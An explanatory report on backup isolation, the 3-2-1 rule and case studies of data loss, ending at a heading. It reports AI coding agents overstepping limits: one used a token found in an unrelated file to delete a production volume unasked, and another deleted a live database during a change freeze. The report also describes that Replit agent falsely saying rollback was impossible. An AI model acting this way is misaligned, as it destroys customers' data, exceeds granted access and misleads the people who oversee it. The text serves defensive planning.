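# Hardware-gapped backups and the limits of the 3-2-1 backup rule when an agent inside the network can reach the offline copy

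## What the 3-2-1 rule protects against, and what "offline" means

The 3-2-1 rule, the best-known rule of thumb for backups, calls for three copies of the data, on two kinds of media, with one copy off-site. Government agencies, universities and storage vendors all teach it. A hardware-gapped backup is a copy that is physically disconnected from the network it protects, for example by unplugging a cable, opening a switch's contacts, or storing a tape cartridge on a shelf. No command from that network can reconnect it.

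The 3-2-1 rule does not require a hardware gap, which matters more once a company uses AI agents on its systems. An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands and calling other software, with credentials that people have given it or that it has found. If those credentials give access to both the live data and the backup storage, the agent alone can delete every copy, no matter how many there are or how far apart they are stored.

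### Backups, snapshots and replicas

People use "backup" for several arrangements that guard against different things. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, uses the word only for a periodic copy from the storage used by production systems (the machines that do the daily work) to separate storage devices, some of which may be offline. A file backup covers chosen files, folders or databases, and an image backup covers a whole device. Each run can leave a dated copy, so a company that keeps thirty nightly backups can return to any of those nights.

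A replica is a second live copy. The storage system writes the same data to at least two places, either at the same moment (synchronous replication) or after a delay (asynchronous replication). If the building with the primary copy burns down, staff switch to the other site. But when somebody empties a folder or drops a database table, the replication software copies that change like any other, and soon neither site has the data. A one-hour delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion within that hour.

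Two-way file syncing has the same defect. McCaffrey, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving the 3-2-1 backup rule for more resilient data*, do not count it as data protection, because a deleted, corrupted or encrypted file reaches every synced device in that state. They recommend copying in one direction only, making the copy unalterable once it arrives, and keeping older versions so that files can be restored from before the damage.

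A snapshot preserves the state of data at one moment. It takes little space because it holds only what differs from a base, usually the live data itself. If the base disappears, the snapshots are often useless, Chandramouli and Hibbard warn. A snapshot can undo a bad edit in minutes but may not help a company that has lost the whole volume. Snapshots also cost more to keep than backups, so they tend not to reach as far back, according to Computer Weekly's *The 3-2-1 backup rule*.

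### Recovery point and recovery time

The recovery point of a restore is how much recent data it loses, and the recovery time is how long it takes. Suppose a shop copies its order database every night at 02:00, and somebody deletes the database at 16:00. The newest copy is fourteen hours old, so the shop loses fourteen hours of orders, which is its recovery point. If staff need five hours to copy the data back and check it, the recovery time is five hours and the shop is running again at 21:00. With one backup a night, the recovery point can be as bad as twenty-four hours.

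Planners usually set both quantities in advance as limits, which they call objectives. The recovery time objective is the longest downtime a business will accept, and the recovery point objective is the most data it will accept losing, as TechTarget's *RPO vs. RTO* explains. The recovery point objective determines how often the business must back up its data. In an example from Chandramouli and Hibbard, a business that can lose no more than five minutes of data needs a snapshot at least every five minutes.

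Isolating a backup makes it less current. A drive that somebody connects once a week may be a week behind, while a replica that is always connected is only seconds behind but is exposed to almost all the same accidents as the original. The *Backup Overview* from dpBestflow, a guide for photographers, recommends having both kinds of copy. A "disaster recovery" copy is kept separate from the original in place, time and handling, and a rolling backup, which updates automatically, covers the work done since the last disaster recovery copy.

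### Where the rule comes from

The photographer Peter Krogh put the 3-2-1 rule into a handbook on managing digital photographs, but sources disagree about the date. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gives 2005, the year of the first edition. Ruggiero and Heckathorn (2012), in *Data Backup Options*, cite page 207 of the second edition, from 2009, and McCaffrey and colleagues also trace the rule to that edition. The idea is older than either edition, since Krogh (2005), in *The DAM Book*, repeats a saying among IT staff that a backup only counts once there are two copies, one of them off-site. At the time, Krogh kept a set of hard drives at a remote location and a set of DVDs locked up in the studio.

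Ruggiero and Heckathorn wrote their paper for US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, and addressed it to everyone from home users to security officers. Krogh had a narrower audience. McCaffrey and colleagues point out that he wrote for people with an archive and no IT department, and told readers with an IT department that they might not need all of his advice.

The 3-2-1 rule works well for the hazards of a photographer's studio, where a drive may fail, a thief may take the computer, or a fire may destroy everything in the room. Using two kinds of media protects against a fault that affects one kind of device. *Concepts* (2025), from the backup software vendor Veeam, gives the more specific reason that two drives bought together were very likely to fail together. The off-site copy protects against fire and theft.

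Sources differ on what the final "1" requires. Ruggiero and Heckathorn ask for one copy off-site, for example outside the home or business. A cloud folder that an office computer can write to and delete from at any time meets that requirement. The wording on dpBestflow is "offsite (or at least offline)". The American Society of Media Photographers launched that site in 2009 (Library of Congress, 2009), and its content comes mainly from books by Krogh and Richard Anderson. Under its wording, offline storage is a fallback for people who cannot manage an off-site copy. Neither source calls for a copy that is both off-site and offline.

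Early guidance on the 3-2-1 rule did consider hackers. The dpBestflow page lists viruses, malicious damage and human error among its threats, and it recommends offline storage and write-once media, preferably off-site, against malicious damage. Ruggiero and Heckathorn tell readers to remove portable media from the computer when the backup finishes. But the advice to disconnect was separate from the three numbers that people remember.

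Later versions of the rule add digits. Veeam's *What is the 3-2-1 Backup Rule?* acknowledges that the original was not designed with ransomware (malicious software that encrypts data and demands payment) in mind, and extends it to 3-2-1-1-0. The extra "1" is a copy that is immutable or air-gapped, and the "0" stands for zero errors when staff test a restore. Testing restores probably costs less than adding that copy. A backup that nobody has ever restored may be incomplete or lack the encryption key it needs, and staff may not discover this until the live data is gone.

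The extra "1" is less clear than it looks. Veeam's best-practice guide accepts a copy that is ["offline, air-gapped, or immutable"]... 

and the "or" matters, because an immutable copy that is still on the network meets the condition that Veeam sets. Other vendors stretch the words further. Lenovo Press describes a copy as "offline" when it is "logically air-gapped", and Veritas treats any off-site copy as an air gap. On dpBestflow's stricter definition, offline storage is a drive with neither its power cable nor its data cable plugged in.

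### Why the copies have to fail independently

Three copies are safer than one only to the extent that they fail for separate reasons. If each copy has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now add a chance *c* that a single actor deletes all three in the same year. Either that happens, with probability *c*, or it does not, with probability 1 − *c*, and then all three copies have to fail on their own. The total is

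*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.01³

With *c* at 0.5%, this comes to 0.005001, or about one in 200, which is some 5,000 times the one in a million expected from three copies. Both percentages are illustrative, but the conclusion does not depend much on them, because a *c* of just one in a million is enough to double the risk.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk of losing everything, independent failures only | The same, with *c* = 0.5% |
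|---|---|---|
| Two reachable copies | 0.01% | 0.50995% |
| Three reachable copies | 0.0001% | 0.50010% |
| Four reachable copies | 0.000001% | 0.50000% |
| Three copies, one of them out of the actor's reach | 0.0001% | 0.00510% |

A fourth reachable copy lowers the total risk by about one part in 5,000. Better disks help no more than that, since they shrink only the term that is already negligible. Moving one of the three copies out of the actor's reach cuts the risk by a factor of about 98, because the actor's deletion must then coincide with an ordinary loss of the remaining copy, which has a 1% chance. The last row applies only if the isolated copy is always out of reach and holds sound data, and real systems meet both conditions only in part.

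The 3-2-1 rule guards against the shared causes of data loss that someone anticipated. Using different media protects against a bad batch of drives, and keeping a copy offsite protects against a fire. Neither protects copies that depend on the same account. McCaffrey and colleagues describe an ordinary case at universities, where a student graduates and the university deletes the student's account along with the files it owned, even if many colleagues had access to them.

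### Grades of separation

A copy is reachable if a command issued from inside the network can read, change or delete it, either directly or through the management system. The management system is the software, accounts and interfaces people use to create, configure and delete storage. It is separate from the path that carries the data, so a company can block the data path with a firewall and still leave the management console open to anyone with the right password.

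Commvault's *Offline Backup Copies* reproduces a similar test from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes security controls. It requires at least one backup destination "not continuously addressable through operating system calls". Read literally, a destination could meet this requirement and still be reachable. Cloud storage is accessed through web requests rather than operating system calls, and a store that is addressable for only part of each day is not "continuously" addressable.

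The useful question to put to any copy is which command from inside could still delete it.

| Where the copy is | Which command from inside could still delete it |
|---|---|
| Another folder or disk on the same machine | An ordinary delete or format command from any account that can write there |
| Another account | A delete command with that account's credentials, or from an administrator who controls both accounts |
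| Another site | The same commands as at the first site, sent over the network; with replication, the original deletion is enough |
| Behind a logical air gap | A command that reopens the port or firewall, followed by a delete command |
| Behind a hardware gap | None while the link is open; while it is closed, any delete command that the store accepts |
| A cartridge on a shelf | None until a person loads it into a drive |

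Keeping a backup at another site doesn't protect it from deletion any better than keeping it under another account, and can protect it less. If one administrator login controls two data centres 500 kilometres apart, any person or program using that login can delete the copies at both. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore recommend separate management systems for the copies a company keeps against attacks, with credentials that regular IT staff do not hold. In public clouds, they recommend at least a separate account.

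A logical air gap is separation by software settings, such as firewall rules or disabled interfaces, while the cable stays in place. Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish a strict air gap, with full physical and network separation, from looser products that keep the data ports shut except during a limited access window, when they take in new data. The looser products shorten the exposure considerably. Their weak point is the control path, the channel that carries the command to open the ports, because anyone who can send commands along it can open them.

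The same test applies to hardware. A relay that physically disconnects a cable does not provide a hardware gap if a server on the protected network can reconnect it. A tape cartridge in a robotic library has a similar weakness because software can make the robot load it, whereas a person must load a cartridge kept on a shelf. Hong Kong's guideline for banks calls for a third, disconnected backup in an attempt to make this kind of separation part of bank supervision.

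With a retention lock, the storage system still receives commands, but its software rejects any that would change or delete the data before a set date. The protection depends on who can change the lock's settings or close the account that holds the data. An intruder may have the owner's privileges, as the group Storm-0501 did when it deleted cloud backups in 2025.

Nobody can erase a cartridge on the shelf over the network, but somebody inside the network can spoil what goes onto the next one. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe attackers who interfere with the backup process, wait until the good copies are too old to be useful, and only then destroy the live data. Improving the gap doesn't prevent this, so the defence is longer retention and regular test restores.

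### What changes with an agent

Most older threats had to get into the network first. A thief needs a stolen password and a virus needs an unpatched machine, and each leaves traces that security software can look for. An agent working inside the network already has valid credentials. Its delete command comes from an approved account over an approved connection, and it resembles the maintenance work the company deployed the agent to do.

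Delayed replicas and staggered backup schedules also protect data by giving a person time to notice damage and stop the next copy from running. An agent can delete a volume, its snapshots and the storage that holds its backups in a few seconds, before anyone can respond. It may do this by accident, by mistaking a backup store for leftover test data or misreading which system a credential belongs to. In April 2026, one command from an agent deleted the company PocketOS's database and its backups.

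Mistakes of this kind fit badly into the usual planning. Chandramouli and Hibbard separate recovery from accidents, including human error, from recovery after an attack. For accidents, they allow copies close to the production systems so that staff can restore quickly, but they note that the closer a copy is, the more likely production machines are to be connected to it. For attacks, they want isolated copies. An agent's error is an accident that can reach as far as an attack, so a company that relies on nearby copies to recover from accidents may lose them in the same few seconds as the data.

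## PocketOS, April 2026: one command deletes a database and its backups

PocketOS, a small company, sells software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database with a single command, and the backups disappeared with it. The database ran on Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's founder and Railway both published accounts, which agree about the command but differ about the access tokens and the backups.

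### The deletion

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that it was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test version of the software where developers try changes before customers use them. The agent hit a credential mismatch, meaning a login that did not fit the system it was for. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a service's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

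To do that, it needed a token, a string of characters that a program sends with a request to prove that it may act for an account. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses for its services. The agent then sent one request to Railway's application programming interface (API), which lets programs give Railway commands. The request contained the token, the volume's identifier and the command `volumeDelete`. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. The volume held the live customer data. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

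When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. This reply is weak evidence about the cause because a language model composes such explanations afterwards, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against reading the apologetic wording as a sign that the model understood what it had done. Still, the guess fits Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that people know production from staging even where the API treats them alike, while an agent often does not.

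PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor adds its own. One rule that the agent quoted to Crane forbids destructive commands in git, the system programmers use to track versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Read literally, that rule did not cover deleting a cloud volume, which is not a git command. Crane puts little weight on the wording. He argues that instructions to a model are only advice, and that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system, where a request can fail regardless of the model's reasoning.

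### A token with more power than its job needed

Railway's API had always run commands from authenticated programs, and it ran the agent's command the same way. Abdelwahab points out that deployment scripts rely on this behavior.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full power over everything in the account, and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access: an account token works everywhere the account holder has access, a workspace token works in one workspace, a project token works in one project or one environment of it, and OAuth lets an outside application act for a user with permissions the user has specifically granted. PocketOS's token had account-wide access. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation steps did not make the choice obvious, and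 that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

Both men may be partly right, because they mean different things by a narrow token. Railway limits where its workspace and project tokens work, while Crane also wanted to limit what a token could do, so that one for changing web addresses could do only that. A token confined to the staging environment would probably have prevented this deletion. But the web addresses customers use probably belong to the production environment, and nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that a production token for managing them would have been unable to delete the production volume.

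An over-broad token is more dangerous when an agent can read the disk where it is stored. Crane had created the PocketOS token himself and knew what it was for, but the agent had only the string, which worked on any command the account could issue. The token was also long-lived, so it still worked after its original job was done. A company that wants to know what an agent could destroy therefore has to list every token the agent's machine can read and check what each one can delete, whatever its intended purpose.

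### Why the backups went too

Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and explains that Railway kept a volume's backups inside that volume. In his view they were really snapshots, which were deleted with the volume, and PocketOS had no other recent copy.

Abdelwahab describes the mechanism differently. He says the old API command performed a cascading delete, which removes an item and everything that depends on it, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer. He does not say where the backups were stored, and his wording leaves open whether their contents still existed. PocketOS could not tell whether they did, because it had no command to restore them.

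Railway had a safeguard against hasty deletion, but it did not cover the API, which the agent used. When someone deleted a volume on the dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could undo the deletion in that time. Until the week of the incident, the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. People mostly use the dashboard, and Abdelwahab notes that agents tend to use the API, so the safeguard mostly covered people, who are slower and more careful than agents.

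Because one request could delete the database and all its recent backups, the number of backups made no difference to the risk (see the earlier calculation of shared causes). The deletion took nine seconds, so an alarm would have had little time to cut a connection.

### The weekend without data

Within ten minutes of the deletion, Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. Cooper replied that the deletion should not have been possible. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the offices had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

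PocketOS also restored a three-month-old backup, the newest one it could recover. Crane does not explain where that copy had been stored or why it survived. It got his customers working again, but without the last three months of data. Stripe kept billing businesses that had signed up during those months, though their accounts were missing from PocketOS's restored database. Crane expected reconciling the records to take weeks.

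Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* calls the event a 30-hour outage. The figure comes from Crane's post, but he wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were already running on the old backup, so the partial restore took less than 30 hours and the full one took longer.

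Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a 27 April message from Crane reporting that Railway had recovered the data. The full recovery therefore came about two days after the deletion, or later. Abdelwahab writes that the customer had all its data back. Crane wrote his gloomier post before the recovery, so it does not contradict this.

### What brought the data back

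Railway customers can schedule their own backups, and the command deleted these. Railway also makes what it calls disaster backups, even for customers who schedule none, and stores them off-site in case of hardware failure, a natural disaster or the loss of a data centre. Abdelwahab does not say outright that the restored data came from a disaster backup, but he gives no other explanation, and Railway told Live Science about the disaster backups when it confirmed the recovery.

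Railway's disaster backup was not reachable from inside PocketOS. Anyone holding PocketOS's token could delete the volume and everything else in the company's account, but Railway offered customers no command that acted on its own off-site store.

Railway's copies were not behind a hardware gap, as far as Railway has described them. They may well have been online, and a Railway engineer, or an agent using that engineer's credentials, might have been able to delete them. The separation between customer accounts and Railway's own accounts was enough to protect the copies here because the agent held only a customer's token.

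PocketOS could have arranged something similar, with less uncertainty, by copying the database to an external drive once a week and unplugging the drive. It would then have lost at most a week of bookings, if the last copy was sound, and the staff could have started the restore on Friday evening without waiting for Railway to answer.

### What Railway changed

Abdelwahab's post describes changes Railway had already made, one it intended to make, and several protections that existed before the incident. Some of these measures stop an agent from issuing a destructive command, while others accept the command but leave time to reverse it.

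| Measure | Status when Railway published its account | What it does to an agent with a token |
|---|---|---|
| 48-hour delay on every deletion through the API | New | Only delays the deletion |
| Delay before a deleted volume's backups go | New | Only delays the deletion |
| Clearer choice of access level when creating a token | Under review | Narrows its reach, if people then choose a lower level |
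| A connection for AI tools with short-lived tokens, limited to projects the user selects | Already available | Narrows its reach, if the agent can find no other token |
| Railway's own agent, which holds destructive operations for a person's review | Already available | Narrows its reach, if people use it in place of other agents |
| "Guardrails" that administrators can switch on | Already available | Nothing here, since neither of the two policies concerns deletion |

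Both completed changes only delay a deletion. An agent with the same token could still issue the same command, and Railway would carry it out two days later unless somebody objected. The measures that limit what an agent can reach apply only if the customer chooses them. Abdelwahab says the agent "skipped past" the existing protections by calling the old API directly, and an agent that finds a forgotten account-wide token on disk can do the same.

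Delayed deletion is still a valuable safeguard. It would have spared PocketOS the whole weekend, because Crane noticed the loss within minutes and could have undone it. But a delay only helps if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes an accounting firm's volume at 18:00 on a Friday, the 48 hours end at 18:00 on Sunday, before anyone opens the application at 09:00 on Monday. An archive that staff consult twice a year is at greater risk, because nobody is likely to miss it within two days. When a customer deleted a volume on the dashboard, Railway sent an email with a link for restoring it, which helps with losses that would otherwise go unnoticed. Abdelwahab does not mention whether a deletion through the API now triggers the same email.

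A storage system with a retention lock would reject the command, while one with delayed deletion would accept it and delete the data after a waiting period unless a person intervened.

Crane had asked for a different safeguard, a confirmation that an agent cannot give on its own, such as a reply to a text message. If nobody answered the request, the data would stay, whereas under Railway's 48-hour delay it is deleted unless someone intervenes in time. This difference matters a lot to a company whose staff are away. But confirmation is also a nuisance for every script that legitimately deletes old volumes, and people who receive many such messages learn to approve them without reading.

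### Two customers whom Railway did not rescue

Railway's support forum shows how far customers could rely on its off-site copies. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer using the name antjanlaban (2026) reported a very similar loss in *Postgres volume lost*. A database service would not start because two volumes were attached in the same place. The customer used the same `volumeDelete` API command to remove one of them, but picked the one with the production data. The customer then asked for any copy from before 20:40 UTC that day.

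A Railway employee answered that the command performed "an immediate, permanent deletion" and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to the dashboard. The employee did not mention disaster backups, which Railway, by Abdelwahab's account, makes for every customer. Perhaps the employee did not know that staff could use them to restore the volume, or perhaps no suitable copy existed. The forum later closed the thread automatically for inactivity.

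Two customers ran the same command within two weeks of each other, and only one got the data back. Crane's post had drawn wide attention and the chief executive was involved, which may have made the difference. Customers could not order a restore from the off-site store. Someone at Railway had to look for the copy and decide to use it.

The other customer, a business that runs children's science classes in Atlantic Canada, lost its bookings, customer records and financial records some time after Railway published its account on 29 April. Railway's remedy did not cover this kind of loss. The customer's representative, docrocket-mad, explained in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that a command inside the database had removed a whole group of tables and everything that depended on them. The volume was intact, but its contents were gone. The customer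 had read about the disaster backups and asked Railway to check for one.

In the pinned answer, someone the forum does not label as Railway staff turned the request down. The writer said that Railway has safeguards for deleting a volume, which is an "infrastructure level event", but that removing tables is an ordinary operation by the database's user, which Railway could not reverse unless the customer had made backups. The writer added that this had nothing to do with willingness to help.

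That explanation is a little puzzling, because a copy of the volume from the previous night would have contained the tables, whatever command later removed them. It would make sense if Railway updated its off-site copy continually, like a replica, so that the copy soon lost the same tables. Neither Abdelwahab nor the forum answer gives the update frequency. The customer accepted the answer and tried to rebuild the data from the database's log of changes, using files saved before anyone restarted the service. At the end of the thread, docrocket-mad remarked that Railway's account of the PocketOS case had arguably given customers the impression that they had more protection than they did.

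An agent with an application's ordinary database login could do the same damage without a Railway token, if that login can delete tables. Neither the 48-hour delay nor a narrower token would help, because the agent would not delete a volume or call Railway's API. The defence is an older copy of the data that the login cannot reach, and docrocket-mad suggested that Railway provide one by default through scheduled exports to separate storage.

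### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Two months before the PocketOS deletion, another agent destroyed a database and its snapshots on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The database belonged to DataTalks.Club, which runs online data engineering courses, and held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard scores. The founder, who writes as alexeyondata, blames himself for the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

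He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description and records everything it manages in a state file. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he put it in the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

He had changed computers and left the Terraform state file on the old one. Without that list of existing infrastructure, Terraform started to create everything again. He stopped it, but it had already made some duplicates. He told the agent to remove only those, and meanwhile copied the Terraform folder over from his old computer. The agent unpacked the folder without his noticing, and the old state file, which listed the whole course platform, replaced the new one. The agent then said that deleting everything through Terraform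 would be cleaner than deleting items one by one, and he let it go ahead. The command `terraform destroy` deleted everything the state file listed, including the database, the network and the servers.

The deletion also removed the database's automatic snapshots. That night he saw in the AWS event log that a backup had run at 02:00, but he found no snapshot to open. AWS support later confirmed that the deletion request had covered both the snapshots and the database. Support staff also found one snapshot that he could not see from his own account. He had upgraded his support plan to get a quick answer, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion, and one table came back with 1,943,200 rows. He does not report how much of the last day's work was missing. If the restored snapshot was the one from 02:00 and the deletion happened at about 23:00,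 the restored data was about 21 hours old at that point.

As at PocketOS, the customer's credentials gave access to the live data and the ordinary backups, but a copy held by the provider survived. The founder had not known about that copy and could not have restored it himself.

His repairs went further than Railway's. The agent is no longer allowed to run Terraform commands or write files, and he now reviews each plan and runs every destructive command himself. He added backups that Terraform does not manage and turned on deletion protection, though he admits that a person or program with the right access can turn it off from the command line. Every night an automatic job restores the latest backup into a new database and runs a simple query on it, so he learns within a day if the backups stop working. The new backups still seem to be in the same AWS account, so an agent with that account's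 full credentials could probably delete them too, but it would need several deliberate steps instead of one command. He was considering separate accounts for development and production on his next project.

### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software by instructing an AI, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes at the time (Fortune, 2025).

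The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, would not work. It was wrong, and he got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had backups and offered a one-click restore of an entire project, according to The Stack. Replit saves checkpoints as the agent works, and its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* lists connected databases among the things each checkpoint captures. Neon, which provides the database service behind this feature, describes how a rollback restores the code and data from the same moment.

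The agent changed the live database but left its saved history alone. It is unclear whether the agent could have deleted the history, because it never tried. A customer who believed the agent's report might have given up or started again from nothing, even though a good copy could be restored with one click. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement. After a deletion, a person should check the management system for surviving copies instead of relying on the agent that caused the damage.

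Replit responded by separating its development and production databases, so an agent doing development work no longer works on the live data. SaaStr adds that Replit's agent now has to consult the company's internal documentation so that it can suggest a rollback when one is possible. This improves the agent's advice but doesn't protect the data.

### The Challenge, October 2026

The role of AI is disputed in a Swedish case from October 2026. The broadcaster TV4 had planned to start the second series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* on 22 November. On 14 October, the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing its sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server that held the finished edit, and that the agent had deleted the whole project. Hundreds of days of work were lost, according to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), a summary of the newspaper's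 report.

TV4 changed its explanation during that day, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. It first blamed a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about any AI. The programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. At about 15:00 TV4 announced that an investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, also reports the final position as human error with no AI involved.

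Lindqvist's early denial did not rule out that someone had deployed an agent badly, but the later statement does, if it is correct. Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, and TV4 has given only the result of its investigation, so outsiders have little evidence to judge by. Until more is known, the case should not count as evidence of how often agents delete things.

The backup lesson is the same in either version. The finished edit was on a server where one mistaken deletion could remove it, and its backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the series again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. Lindqvist called this "no problem", apart from the lost time. It is not public whether the footage was beyond the reach of the deletion or just in a different folder from the one somebody deleted. Disconnecting a backup would not help if it fails without anyone noticing, but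 a test restore of the edit might have exposed the fault while the original still existed.

### Who controlled the surviving copy

| Case | Lost in the deletion | Survived | Who could restore it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database | Earlier saved state of the project | The customer | Not reported |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Live database and its automatic snapshots | A snapshot hidden from the customer | AWS only | About 24 hours |
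| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live database and the volume's backups | A three-month-old backup | The customer | Under about 30 hours |
| | | Railway's off-site copy | Railway only | About two days or more |
| The Challenge, October 2026 | Finished edit, whose backup had already failed | Raw footage | The production company | Months, by editing again |

At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the recent copy survived because the provider controlled it, so neither the agent nor the customer could reach it. Both founders spent hours not knowing whether their data still existed. The Railway customer who ran the same command on 13 April was told only that the deletion was permanent.

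## CloudNordic, 2023, and Maersk, 2017: a temporary connection and an accidental disconnection

Attackers who take over a hosting company can destroy copies like those that rescued PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. In August 2023, attackers encrypted the backups of the Danish host CloudNordic along with its customers' data. In 2017, the Danish shipping company Maersk lost tens of thousands of Windows machines to malware, then rebuilt its network from one server that a power cut had switched off. Human attackers caused both losses, and no AI agent was involved.

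### What CloudNordic lost

At 04:00 on Friday 18 August, the attackers shut down all of CloudNordic's systems. They also hit its sister company Azero, according to Security Boulevard's *Danish Hosting Firms Lose All Customer Data in Ransomware Attack*. They had encrypted the disks and demanded a ransom, which CloudNordic said it could not and would not pay.

CloudNordic told most of its customers that they had lost everything stored with it, in a notice reproduced in English in LowEndBox's *Danish Cloud Hosting Provider, CloudNordic, Loses All Client Data After Ransomware Attack* (2023). The Danish press counted "hundreds" of affected companies, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Danish hosting firms lose all customer data in ransomware attack*. CloudNordic's director, Martin Haslund Johansson, did not expect any customers to stay.

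CloudNordic could rebuild its web servers, mail servers and name servers (the machines that tell a browser where to find a domain), but without any of their data. Customers could keep their domains there, upload their websites again and create new mailboxes. The company had also lost the customers' domain records, and it suggested copying them from SecurityTrails, an outside website that lists such records. BornCity's *CloudNordic* (2023) mentions web archives as a source for lost pages.

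Some customers still had old email on their own computers. CloudNordic warned them to add the new mailbox as a separate account, because editing the existing account would make the mail program delete the old messages. Presumably the program would have synced with the empty mailbox, another example of the defect of two-way syncing. Everything customers could salvage in these ways was outside CloudNordic's network.

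### From a quiet infection to every backup

CloudNordic calls its explanation a "best estimate". The press reports repeat the company's statement, so the sequence below rests on its word alone.

1. Some servers in one data centre carried an infection that the attackers had not yet used. The servers had a firewall and antivirus software, and CloudNordic did not know about the infection.
2. The company moved servers from that data centre to another.
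3. During the move, staff wired servers from previously separate networks to the internal network that CloudNordic used to manage all its servers.
4. Through that network, the attackers got into the central administration systems and the backup systems.
5. Through the backup system, they reached all the storage, the replication backup system and the secondary backup system.
6. They encrypted the disks of every server and both the primary and the secondary backup, and all the machines crashed.

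The separate networks had kept a gap between the infected servers and the management system. CloudNordic calls the wiring unfortunate, which suggests a mistake, and does not say how long it stayed in place. A short connection would have been enough, because once the attackers had a foothold in the administration systems, unplugging the moved servers would not have removed the attackers.

The same danger applies to a disconnected backup store whenever somebody connects it. An infection can spread in either direction between the production network and the store. If the infection is dormant, a check for unusual activity just before connecting may find nothing. Planned access windows shorten the connection, but malware already in place can run when the link opens. A Reddit user quoted by Security Boulevard raised a similar worry about air gaps, asking what happens if a technician plugs in a compromised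 device.

The reach of a temporary connection therefore matters as much as its duration. The servers CloudNordic moved could reach the network that controlled everything else. If staff had wired them only to a port that carried customer traffic, the backups would have been much harder for the infection to reach.

### Why the backup system reaches everything

Backup software must be able to read every production disk, write to every backup store, delete expired copies, and overwrite live disks to restore servers. Anyone who controls software with all these powers can destroy the originals and the copies from the same console.

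CloudNordic had live data, a replica and a secondary backup, so it had at least the three copies the 3-2-1 rule requires. The company does not mention an offline copy. It believes the attackers encrypted whole disks from the administration systems without opening the customers' virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical server). Strong passwords or antivirus software inside those machines could not have stopped that.

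A company can divide these powers by having the secondary store fetch new copies itself, using a login that can only read the primary store, and delete expired copies on its own schedule. The backup server then needs no login to the secondary store. An intruder on the backup server could still ruin the live data, the primary backup and any later copies, but would need a second set of credentials to delete the older copies. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend separating management systems in this way.

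### How NotPetya spread through Maersk

NotPetya was malware that looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. Its makers distributed it through an update to MEDoc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the start of the infection at Maersk to 22 June 2017, when a server in the company's Ukrainian office received the update. NotPetya lay dormant for five days. On 26 June, an administrator logged in to the server, exposing their credentials to the malware. On 27 June, NotPetya spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes and encrypted the infected systems in about an hour. Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers.

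NotPetya could use stolen credentials, so it did not depend on finding unpatched machines. It looked for machines that accepted Windows file-sharing connections and tried to copy itself to them. On domain controllers and other servers, it also tried to get a list of the machines on each part of the network, according to Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017).

Adam Banks, who led Maersk's response, decided to shut down the whole network after the operations centre reported odd behaviour. He said the shutdown took six to eight hours (Infosecurity Magazine, *#Infosec2025*, 2025). Disconnecting by hand was far too slow because the malware needed only minutes. In the Copenhagen office, 8 of 3,492 computers still worked.

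### More than a hundred domain controllers

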